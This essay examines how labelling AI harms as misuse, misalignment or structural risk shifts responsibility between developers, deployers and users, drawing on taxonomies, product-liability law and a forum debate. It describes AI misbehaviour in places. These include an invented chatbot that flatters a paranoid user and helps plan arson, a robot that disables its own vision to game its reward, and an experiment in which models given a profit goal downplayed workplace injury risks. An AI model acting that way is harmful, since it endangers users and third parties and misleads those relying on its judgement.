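# Who is held responsible when AI harm is called misuse, misalignment or structural risk

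## The categories of AI risk and the charges against them

Researchers, companies and governments usually sort AI risks by the cause of the harm. They call it misuse when a person uses a system for a harmful or forbidden purpose. They call it an accident when a system behaves in a way that neither its makers nor its users intended, or misalignment if the system was pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers did not intend. Structural risk covers harm that arises from competition, incentives and institutions rather than from any one actor's malice or error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a panel of experts prepares for governments, uses a version of this scheme with the categories misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but cautions that these are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

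The people who drew up these labels mostly wanted to plan research and prevention. Critics object that the labels also shift blame away from the companies that build and sell the systems. The dispute involves the developer, which builds a model; the deployer, which offers it in a product; and the user, who operates it. One company is often both developer and deployer.

### From misuse and accidents to structure

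Karnofsky had already separated misuse from accidents in May 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. Misuse risks came from powerful technology in the hands of authoritarians, terrorists and other seekers of power. Accident risks came from capable systems that pursue badly specified goals in unexpected ways. The remaining "other risks" were the effects of widespread use, such as automation that worsens many people's job prospects. Karnofsky expected to give these less attention because he thought they would probably arrive gradually, do less extreme damage and already have more people working on them. He discussed competition under accidents, since institutions "racing" to deploy might take too few precautions.

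A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined "accident" in terms engineers could work with, as unintended harmful behaviour that may result from "poor design" of an AI system in real use. It sorted accidents by where the designer's work went wrong. The designer might write down the wrong objective, have the right one but find it impractical to check often, or train the system on poor data. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. An early definition of "accident" therefore already referred to the maker's work. But the paper's five research problems are all technical, and do not include a decision to launch too soon. The paper mentions misuse in one line near the end, under "abuse".

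*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers only deliberate attacks on the security of people, organisations or societies, and leaves unintended harm to the AI safety literature. It also excludes "system-level threats" that arise when actors who mean no harm interact, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety, though it describes these threats as real and urgent.

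The political scientist Allan Dafoe, one of the 26 authors, helped to fill that gap the next year. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept the two existing categories but criticized them for what they leave out. People who think in terms of misuse look at the person who did the harm, while those who think in terms of accidents look at the system that failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both "tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain". The policies that come to mind then address only that step, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of culpable individuals.

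The structural perspective they add rests on a counterfactual. If the danger would remain about the same after changing one agent's behaviour, say by making a malicious user less malicious or an engineer more careful, its important causes lie in the surrounding situation. The essay compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. AI can alter the situation in which people decide, for instance by making a country's nuclear forces easier to find and so giving it a reason to strike early in a crisis. Existing pressures can also shape how people build and use AI, which makes safety, in the essay's view, a political problem as well as a technical one.

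Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural pressure with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first treated the crash as a technical accident caused by brittle computer vision. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The remedies the essay draws from the case include regulation and clear legal liability, as well as better engineering.

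"Structural" began as a way of looking at any risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, since structural causes can lie behind misuse and accidents too. Many later writers have nonetheless used the word for a separate class of harms, and it matters which meaning a speaker intends.

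### How misalignment came to stand beside accident

The vocabulary changed again as developers began to worry about systems with aims of their own. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the dangers of highly capable AI as "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The company's later *How we think about safety and alignment* keeps misuse and societal disruption but replaces accidents with "misaligned AI".

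Other writers kept both ideas and separated them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes organisational failures, which lead to accidents, from "rogue AIs", where the cause is internal to the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides the old category into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent; in a mistake it does not know that the harm will follow. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so that a system knows a reason for its output if the reason is present somewhere in the model or its training, even if the model could never put it into words. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, therefore counts as misalignment, while a joke about death that upsets a user is a mistake if the system did not know the user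 was at a funeral.

The same paper calls the sources of misalignment "properties of the AI system itself". Amodei and colleagues wrote about a designer who gets the objective wrong, while Shah and colleagues write about a model whose specification is wrong. A person may have chosen that specification in both cases, but the newer wording makes the person easier to overlook.

The boundary between misuse and misalignment has also become less clear. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling it to act on its own. After that, events look much the same as if the system had gone wrong by itself, except that a person gave the opening instruction.

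### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can be at least four different questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility, the widest sense of responsibility, means that someone or something was a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to cause the event. Many factors pass this test for any given harm, so identifying a cause does little to settle who is to blame.

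Moral responsibility concerns whether an act was really someone's own and whether that person or institution must answer for it. Legal liability is exposure to a sanction, such as damages or punishment. Both usually presuppose causation, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence.

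The remaining sense, role-responsibility, covers the tasks and duties that go with a position. These can concern the future, and they include the duty to prevent the next harm. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI expresses this sense as a question: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?"

A label can misdirect one of these kinds of responsibility without affecting the others. A developer might classify a fraud as "misuse" and spend heavily on detecting fraudsters. It has then accepted the forward-looking duty, but whether it owes the victims any money is still open. Or a court might order a company to pay for harm done by a "misaligned" model, and the company might then retrain the model without changing its launch procedure. The company has been held liable, but it has applied its duty to prevent a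 repeat too narrowly.

Porter and colleagues hold what they describe as the standard view, that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. A description of harm in which the system is the only actor therefore leaves nobody who can be held responsible.

### One invented case, described four ways

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot in September. A rival announces its own for June, and the company's head of product brings the launch forward three months. To meet the new date, the safety team drops its tests of conversations lasting many days. During training, human raters had given higher marks to replies that agreed with the user.

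After the launch, a man in acute distress spends a week telling the chatbot that his neighbour is plotting against him, and the chatbot agrees. He then writes that he wants to burn down the neighbour's workshop, and the chatbot helps him plan it. The fire injures the neighbour. The company's acceptable use policy, which binds every customer, forbids using the chatbot to plan violence.

Classifying the case as misuse puts the focus on the man, who went against the developer's wishes and the terms he had accepted by asking for help with a crime. The state can prosecute him, but the developer also has work to do. It can train the model to refuse such requests, run classifiers that flag dangerous conversations, and cut off users who trigger them repeatedly. Shah and colleagues list measures of all these kinds under misuse. This classification deals poorly with the week before the request, because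 it takes the man's intention as given when the chatbot may have helped to form it.

Classifying the case as misalignment puts the focus on the chatbot, which flattered a man out of touch with reality and then assisted him, something its developers never wanted. OpenAI's definition of misalignment covers this because it includes systems that lead people to act as they otherwise would not. The remedies are to change what raters reward during training, help raters get better at spotting harmful agreement, and have a second system monitor the chatbot. If the man had hidden his purpose behind innocent-looking questions, Shah and colleagues would probably call the same help a mistake and recommend wider testing and a slower, staged release.

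Described as structural risk, the case is about the race with the rival. Any company in that position would have felt pressure to cut tests, and might have lost its customers to a faster competitor if it had waited. The natural remedies apply to every company at once: a legal minimum of testing, a regulator able to enforce it, and liability rules that make haste expensive. But the case does not fit the category of structural risk as Shah and colleagues define it, which covers only harms that a change in one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented. Keeping the dropped tests might well have prevented this harm. The structural perspective of 2019 still applies, because it helps explain why the company dropped the tests.

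Told as a company decision, the story is that a head of product moved a date, a safety team gave up a test, and executives let both happen. This description suggests giving safety staff the power to stop a launch, recording who approved what, and making the company compensate the neighbour. It also raises the question of how culpable the company was, which the split between misuse and accident leaves out. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* set out the law's finer scale, which runs from intent through a known side effect, recklessness and negligence to an accident that nobody could have expected. If the company knew that long conversations were a weak spot, it may have been reckless, but the two-way split would still class its conduct as an accident because it intended no harm. The weakness of this description is that a different head of product might have made the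 same choice under the same pressure.

All four accounts fit the facts, but each picks out a different cause. A reader who sees only one will tend to think first of the remedy that goes with it.

### The charges as testable claims

Critics make a separate accusation against each label. Put as claims that could turn out true or false, they run as follows.

1. Calling a harm "misuse" moves responsibility from the developer to the user, beyond what the user's conduct warrants.
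2. Calling a harm "misalignment", or an "accident", turns decisions that a company made into properties of a machine, so that the company answers for less than it should.
3. Calling a harm "structural" presents choices that governments and companies could make differently as technical hazards or impersonal forces, so that nobody has to defend those choices.

Each claim has two parts: a factual one, that people who use or hear the label assign responsibility differently from people who describe or hear about the same events in other words, and a judgement that this difference is a mistake. If a user lies to get past careful safeguards, most of the blame may belong to him, in which case a label that directs blame at him is not unfair. Each claim also has to be about a particular kind of responsibility, because the charge against "misuse" could be right about moral blame and wrong about legal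 liability, or the reverse.

Analyzing what the words mean can show that a charge is coherent, but it probably can't settle any of the three charges. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk), argues that calling a harm an "accident" excuses developers. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" sounds to him like an accusation when applied to a deployed product, while "structural" suggests that nobody was in the wrong. Because informed people hear the same word in opposite ways, its effect has to be measured. Experiments do this by describing the same events to people in different ways and asking whom they blame. They are most relevant to "misuse" and "misalignment", where the rival candidates for blame are easy to name.

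The taxonomies are evidence on all three charges, since they record which duties their authors attach to each category and which problems they set aside. History is also evidence on "misuse", because makers of cars, guns and tobacco faced the question of whether their customers were to blame for harm long before AI companies did. Contracts and court cases show whether a developer can use the word as a legal defence. For "misalignment", investigations of real incidents show whether talk of a wayward system draws attention away from the people who ran it. Legislation matters most for the charge against "structural risk". If the term obscures politics, lawmakers who adopt it should tend to produce technical standards and appeals for coordination, and bills that place enforceable duties on named companies would count against the charge.

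## Whether "misuse" shifts responsibility from developers to users

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, accuse AI companies of routinely passing blame to their users. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the US Senate that the company wants to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible" with its tool. They also cite the notice telling ChatGPT users to check important information. The companion app Character.ai reminded users that they were not talking to a real person, while teenagers could still use it. They argue that in these cases the company could have changed its product's design but instead asked users to be careful.

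The argument that the word "misuse" helps to shift blame has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Calling a harm misuse names the user as its cause.
2. The developer decided what the system could do, which safeguards it had and who could get it.
3. With so many users, the developer could predict that some would misuse it.
4. An account that names only the user therefore leaves out a party who is also responsible.

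### Testing the premises

"Misuse" points to the user because it describes a person's purpose, but it does not make that person the only cause. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use the label while arguing for limits on some AI capabilities and on who can access them, which would constrain developers. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* imagines a businessman, Bob, who knowingly lets AI systems devote the universe's resources to businesses like his own. That sounds like misuse by Bob, but the technology's makers or legislators may also have left the decision to him by accident.

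Calling a harm "misuse" shifts blame from developers to users only when the speaker names the user and no one else. Maitra and colleagues give few examples of this. Someone who believes a confident false answer, or grows attached to a companion app, is using the product much as the company intended. Their evidence supports a wider complaint about asking too much of users. They accept that users keep some responsibility, as lawyers do when they cite invented cases in court. They also worry that talk of personal conduct crowds out collective remedies, but this idea comes from research on climate debates and is still a hypothesis for AI.

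The premise about the developer's choices is mostly right. A developer decides which requests a model refuses, whether to monitor accounts for signs of crime, and whether to host the model itself or publish the weights, which lets anyone run a copy and try to remove the refusals. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a less obvious choice. An AI agent can be a proxy that copies its user's appetite for risk, or an off-the-shelf tool whose level of caution the developer sets or keeps within a narrow range. If a reckless user's proxy causes harm, the developer still chose to make it copy the user's recklessness.

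A developer can predict that some customers will commit fraud, but not which ones. In March 2023, Anderljung and Hazell reported that people were already using AI to automate fraud, make harmful fake images and identify dangerous toxins. Forecasts of rare catastrophes are less certain. The forum post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* concludes that none of the public evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons is completely decisive, but it urges early action because the possible losses are so large.

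Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A kitchen knife maker chooses to make its blades sharp and knows that a few buyers will stab someone, but hardly anyone holds it responsible for the stabbings. The argument also needs the premise that the developer could reasonably have done something to prevent the misuse and didn't. Product law has long dealt with the question of whether a manufacturer could reasonably have prevented misuse.

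### Foreseeable misuse in product law

In the United States, a customer's misuse of a product does not automatically defeat a claim that its design was defective. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law influence many courts, set out the main test in 1998. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Foreseeable risks include those from predictable misuse. A chair maker should expect people to stand on the seat to change a light bulb, but need not plan for someone who balances on the backrest. A person suing an AI developer under this test would have to identify the missing safeguard and show that it was worth having. Some states instead, or also, ask how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a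 product.

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider (roughly, the developer) states the intended purpose in its own instructions and advertising. It can't avoid the definition by stating a narrow purpose, because what is foreseeable depends on how people behave. The definition creates no duty by itself, but the Act uses it mainly to require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess the risks of such misuse. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed that duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

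The same amendment applies the idea by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make the material. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the lawmakers' reasoning, adds that safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and that a deployer who gets around them is still in breach.

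Under the Act, the term "misuse" adds to the provider's duties, and a case against the deployer does not weaken the case against the provider. A private person acting for personal reasons does not count as a deployer and is covered by other laws instead, including criminal law.

Compensation falls under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody proves negligence. It counts software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

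Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of private data. In the earlier invented case, a chatbot helped a man burn down his neighbour's workshop. If the chatbot was defective, the neighbour could claim for the injury, but not for the workshop if it was used only for business. Someone who lost savings to an AI-written fraud could not claim, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. It also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

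The draft directive, the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), required courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", but the final article mentions only use. In the recitals, the European Union still explains that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Arson hardly fits that description, so a developer could argue that its system isn't defective just because a criminal exploited it. But under the directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

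### When a crime breaks the chain

The developer's main legal defence in such cases is intervening cause. When someone else's later act contributes to a harm, a court may decide that this act displaces the earlier party's responsibility. US lawyers call such an act a superseding cause, and the earlier party is not liable. Deliberate crimes are the classic candidates, because responsibility for a free and informed decision to do harm seems to belong to the person who made it.

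Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that the company could have made a version that would not explode. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause that the manufacturer could not have foreseen. The court reasoned in part that building such a bomb was so complicated that only a few people could do it.

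A large exception is that a crime does not excuse the earlier party if its conduct was careless because that crime was likely. A hotel that leaves its room locks broken can't avoid responsibility by blaming the burglar. For an AI developer, much therefore depends on how likely and how specific the misuse was. The reasoning in the fertiliser case would help a developer less if its model could guide a novice through the difficult steps. A usage policy that forbids a particular crime also shows that the company had thought of it.

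### Phishing emails and laptops

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent most misuse by changing the model. Their newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email tries to trick its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, but its text may only mention an urgent deadline, as ordinary office emails do. The model that drafts the text has no information about what the link leads to, so developers can't be sure of blocking phishing emails unless they stop the model from writing emails at all.

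They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary biology questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. In research they cite, true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that defences should mainly be placed where attacks arrive, as email scanners are. Exceptions include AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

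Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who opposed a California AI safety bill, argues in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology like a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe because everything depends on what someone does with it. He concedes that some products are different, such as a badly built aeroplane, which is dangerous even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

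Neither argument frees developers of all responsibility. Ng wants people to take responsibility for the applications they build, and that includes the companies that train the leading models, since they also build the most popular chatbots. The laptop comparison is weak for those products because a laptop's manufacturer does not normally handle its customers' requests or have the chance to refuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the good ones, but that the law has no tool to enforce this.

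They would start by making anyone who hosts a model monitor and report misuse. An account with hundreds of requests is easier to judge than a single request, and an attack that has already happened can reveal what the requests were for. They also want outsiders to lead the testing, because a developer has a reason not to check whether its own model is useful for hacking. If it found that the model was, and had no way to prevent that use, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

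Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures do belong in the model, while others belong in the product around it or the setting where it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, similarly distinguish "upstream" work on general models from the "downstream" approach of traditional engineers, who assess a self-driving car, for example, against the roads and weather where it will operate.

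The case for developers acting to prevent misuse has probably become stronger since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's example was a model drafting a single email. An agent that researches the target, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords carries out most of the crime, so its developer has a much better chance of recognising it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

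Narayanan and Kapoor connect monitoring with the principle of the least cost avoider, which places the burden on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and in a year one in 100,000 of them uses it to swindle somebody by email. If the average loss is $20,000, the 1,000 victims lose $20 million in total.

The developer could flag suspicious accounts and pay staff to review them, for $6 million a year. The reviews would also interrupt a million honest users, at a cost of $3 each in wasted time, which brings the total to $9 million. Suppose this stops 60% of the frauds. Email companies could instead improve their filters, and potential victims could protect themselves:

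| Measure | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews suspicious accounts | $9 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| Email companies improve their filters | $4 million | $14 million | $10 million |
| 50 million people each take a $2 precaution | $100 million | $16 million | −$84 million |

The developer's reviews are worth having if nobody else acts, but the email companies can prevent losses more cheaply. Once their filters are running, only $6 million of losses remain. The reviews would prevent perhaps $3.6 million of that and still cost $9 million. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context also matters, because if the developer had to judge each email in isolation and interrupted four million honest users, its costs would rise to $18 million, which is more than the reviews would save even without the filters.

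Now suppose users misuse the system to make fake nude pictures of colleagues, and the total harm is the same. No filter can catch a picture before it does damage, and only the developer, apart from the user, can act before the picture exists. If the developer can again prevent $12 million of harm by spending $9 million, and nobody else can prevent it for less, the developer is the cheapest avoider.

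People who misuse AI deserve most of the blame for the harm, because they could prevent it simply by behaving decently. But the law already threatens them with punishment and has failed to deter them. A developer can have a duty to act even if it is less to blame than they are.

### Dividing one loss

Moral blame is not a fixed quantity. If two people plan a burglary together, each can be fully to blame for it. Courts have to divide money, however, and in many US states juries do so by giving each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose the arson case comes to a jury, the neighbour's loss is $100,000, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the man and 30% to the company. The man has no money. What the company pays then depends on the rule:

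| Rule | Company pays | Neighbour goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability: each party owes the whole sum | $100,000 | $0 |
| Several liability: each party owes only its own share | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| The arson is a superseding cause | $0 | $100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the company may try to recover $70,000 from the man, but it bears the loss if he can't pay. Raising his share to 80% would make no difference to the neighbour. Under several liability, the same change would cut the company's payment to $20,000. But if a separate deployer had sold the chatbot, the jury might take the extra ten points from the deployer's share and leave the developer's at 30%.

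Under the new EU directive, if a court finds the chatbot defective, a third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, as in the table's first row. However, the court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault. Most US states also reduce an award for the victim's own fault, and many refuse it altogether once the victim's share of the fault passes about half. A finding of misuse is therefore especially useful to a company when the user is the person who was hurt, as in lawsuits over users' suicides.

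### When the misuser owns the system

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that "misuse" covers two threats with different remedies. One comes from weak outsiders whom AI makes dangerous, such as terrorists who could not otherwise build a biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to build one and failed. The other threat comes from people who are already powerful and control the AI system legitimately. A head of government might use AI to make his rule permanent, or an AI company's chief executive might use its models to seize power.

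Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against outsiders, but much less against a chief executive who can authorise a version without refusals. Security against theft doesn't help against someone who already has access to the model. Shlegeris suggests protection against insiders, and more transparency about what AI companies are doing so that a small group would find it harder to grab power unnoticed. He objects to discussions that imply they address both insiders and outsiders when their remedies work only against outsiders, because a company can then think it has dealt with the main dangers of its own work.

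Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse and concentration of power as separate threats. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo proposes looking at which group of people and AIs is trying to grab power illegitimately, and he includes law-breaking corporations as well as terrorists among such groups.

If a company's own leaders are the likely misusers, the developer and the user are the same party, so there is no customer to blame. The "misuse" label can still protect the company, because a plan that covers only misuse by customers ignores what its executives might do. Refusals may help even here, as one reply to Shlegeris points out. If the company's ordinary models refused to help with a coup, its chief executive would have to obtain a version that didn't, and the company could make that hard to do alone.

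## Whether "accident" and "misalignment" hide company decisions

In his forum post of January 2023, Krueger predicted that companies would deploy AI negligently unless someone regulated them, and that some of the people responsible would know better. He argued that calling a resulting catastrophe an "accident" would absolve those people, because the word suggests bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. He thought "misuse" would also be wrong, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. He asked others to stop sorting risks into accident and misuse.

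### What is left of the case against "accident"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Krueger that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Calling a crash an accident doesn't excuse a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and drives through the door of an IKEA. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name, and its report still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah pointed to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Shah agreed with Krueger only about situations that don't involve deploying a product.

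Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, agreed with Krueger. He wrote that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word "accident", and that a child who says breaking a vase was an accident is asking not to be blamed. Byrnes answered that the child is asking to be blamed less than if they had broken it on purpose. The parents will probably say "you should have been more careful", which accepts that it was an accident and still blames the child.

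Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange, because in ordinary English an "accident" is unintended but can still result from carelessness. Some listeners do hear the word as an excuse, and Byrnes ended by promising to add a few words of clarification for them.

Rob Bensinger defended the division itself because he thought it reflects a real difference in whether the developers intended the bad outcome. He would count it as an accident if someone tried to become dictator with AI and lost control of it, because that person's wishes made no difference to what happened. Bensinger also opposed renaming the category "recklessness", arguing that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

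Krueger asked in return whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or merely knew that it was likely. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote elsewhere in the thread. Bensinger's test doesn't handle this distinction well, because it would class the invented arson case as an accident even if the company had known that long conversations were a weak spot. Seb Farquhar, another participant, placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between the two categories.

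Krueger also called Shah's comment a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against his own preferred term, "structural". He later added to the post that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a pair that covers everything. Byrnes agreed with that part. He gave the example of two countries going to war with AI on both sides and humanity dying in the crossfire, where neither label fits because each system may have done what its generals wanted.

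The narrower objection therefore still holds. The pair has no separate category for harm that people knowingly risked, though much of the blame for an AI disaster might belong in that category.

Real crashes support this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares actual failures with the problems defined by Amodei and colleagues. One failure was the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which the test driver was looking at a phone. Managers could review how their drivers behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the Board criticised the car's use of the steering wheel to monitor whether the driver was paying attention.

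The Board's job is to investigate accidents, and using that word didn't stop it from looking at managers and product design. But the technical scheme of Amodei and colleagues has no category for managers who don't check on their drivers. Raji and Dobbe also object that the scheme assumes designers mean well. A company may build a product knowing that it harms people outside the company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past disasters, calls it a misconception that such disasters are unforeseeable freak accidents.

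### What "misalignment" leaves out

"Misalignment" is open to stronger criticism because it describes a fault in the machine. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a response by AI critics to a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It argues that harms often result from basic design choices and from how companies deliver their models, and that treating "misaligned" AI as a threat to human survival helps developers "evade accountability".

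Several of these authors work at Google, so the complaint comes partly from inside the industry. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values, relying instead on which outputs people prefer. That is evidence about the field's philosophy, but it doesn't show whether people who hear "misaligned" blame the company less. For that claim, they cite earlier critics.

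Another way to examine the charge is to list the decisions behind a model's behaviour and check which ones the term covers. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) catalogues many of the choices organisations make when aligning a model, from who rates its answers to how they define harm. The table adds decisions about release and compares the full list with Shah and colleagues' definition. That definition covers harm that arises from the system or its training, including flawed data and rewards, for reasons the system's designers would not endorse.

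| Decision | What people choose | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as success at a task | Yes |
| Reward | Who rates the answers, by what guidelines, and who settles disagreements | Yes |
| Training data | What to include, and how to check its quality | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions for the model in a product | Unclear, especially if the deployer wrote them |
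| Test conditions | Which failures to look for, in what setting and for how long | No |
| Release | The date, who gets access, and who can stop the launch | No |
| Monitoring | What to watch for, and when to withdraw the model | No |

So the term covers the decisions that shape the model but not those that expose people to it. In the invented case of the chatbot that encouraged an arsonist, an investigator looking for "misalignment" would find the raters who rewarded agreement but miss the head of product who brought the launch forward and the tests that the safety team dropped.

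The definition also depends on what the designers would endorse. If a company wants its chatbot to flatter customers so that they keep coming back, and the flattery harms them, the chatbot is not misaligned under this definition, because it is doing what its designers wanted.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) avoids this result by asking whom a system is aligned with. Economists call a person who delegates a task a "principal", and LaCroix counts both the company that profits from an AI system and the people it affects as its principals. A system can then be aligned with the company but misaligned with the public. In one of LaCroix's examples, software predicts crime from past arrests. Arrest records measure where police have been more than where crime happens, so the software sends more police to neighbourhoods that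 already had too many, and the arrests they make there become new data. The residents, who suffer most from the error, have the least power to correct it.

Calling a system "misaligned" can amount to accusing its developer, depending on whose wishes the system is judged against. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) compares the traits that 153 workers and 193 developers preferred in AI systems for 84 tasks. It counts a system as misaligned if its traits differed from those the workers wanted, and holds the developers responsible if they deliberately designed the unwanted trait, such as making a system imaginative when workers wanted a practical one to draft reports. This rule is too lenient when workers and developers wanted the same trait and an incident followed, because it clears the developers however little testing they did.

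### When the company asks for profit

Some experiments show how much a model's behaviour can depend on a sentence that a company writes. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight models from eight companies play a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products. Each model read an internal document containing an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for telling the board. The model rated the seriousness of the problem and recommended whether to tell the board.

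In some runs, the system prompt included an extra paragraph telling the model that its primary objective was to maximise profitability, and warning it equally against escalating routine matters and missing serious risks. A longer version also described the consequences of both mistakes. Everything else stayed the same. Each model ran 50 times on every combination of the three documents and three prompt versions, for 3,600 runs in all.

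| System prompt | Runs that dismissed the risk, compared with no profit goal | Runs that recommended telling the board |
|---|---|---|
| No profit goal | – | 74.4% |
| Profit goal | +6.8 percentage points | 60.5% |
| Profit goal, with the costs of both mistakes | +5.4 percentage points | 66.0% |

The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their reasoning traces. But when given the profit goal, they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it (36.1% of traces, up from 24.2%), and they also rated the same facts as less severe.

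To test whether the models were simply following instructions, So ran a further experiment on four of them, without the warning against needless escalation. A profit goal raised the share of runs that dismissed the risk by 8.3 points, and goals of growth or efficiency raised it by 9.7. A safety goal had almost no effect. So argues that obedient models would have become more cautious when told to put safety first, so the profit effect must be a failure of alignment. That inference is shaky, because the safety goal may have repeated an instruction the models already had, while the profit goal competed with it. Company policies in the main experiment's prompts told the models to report worrying safety trends to the board, and the follow-up may have kept those policies.

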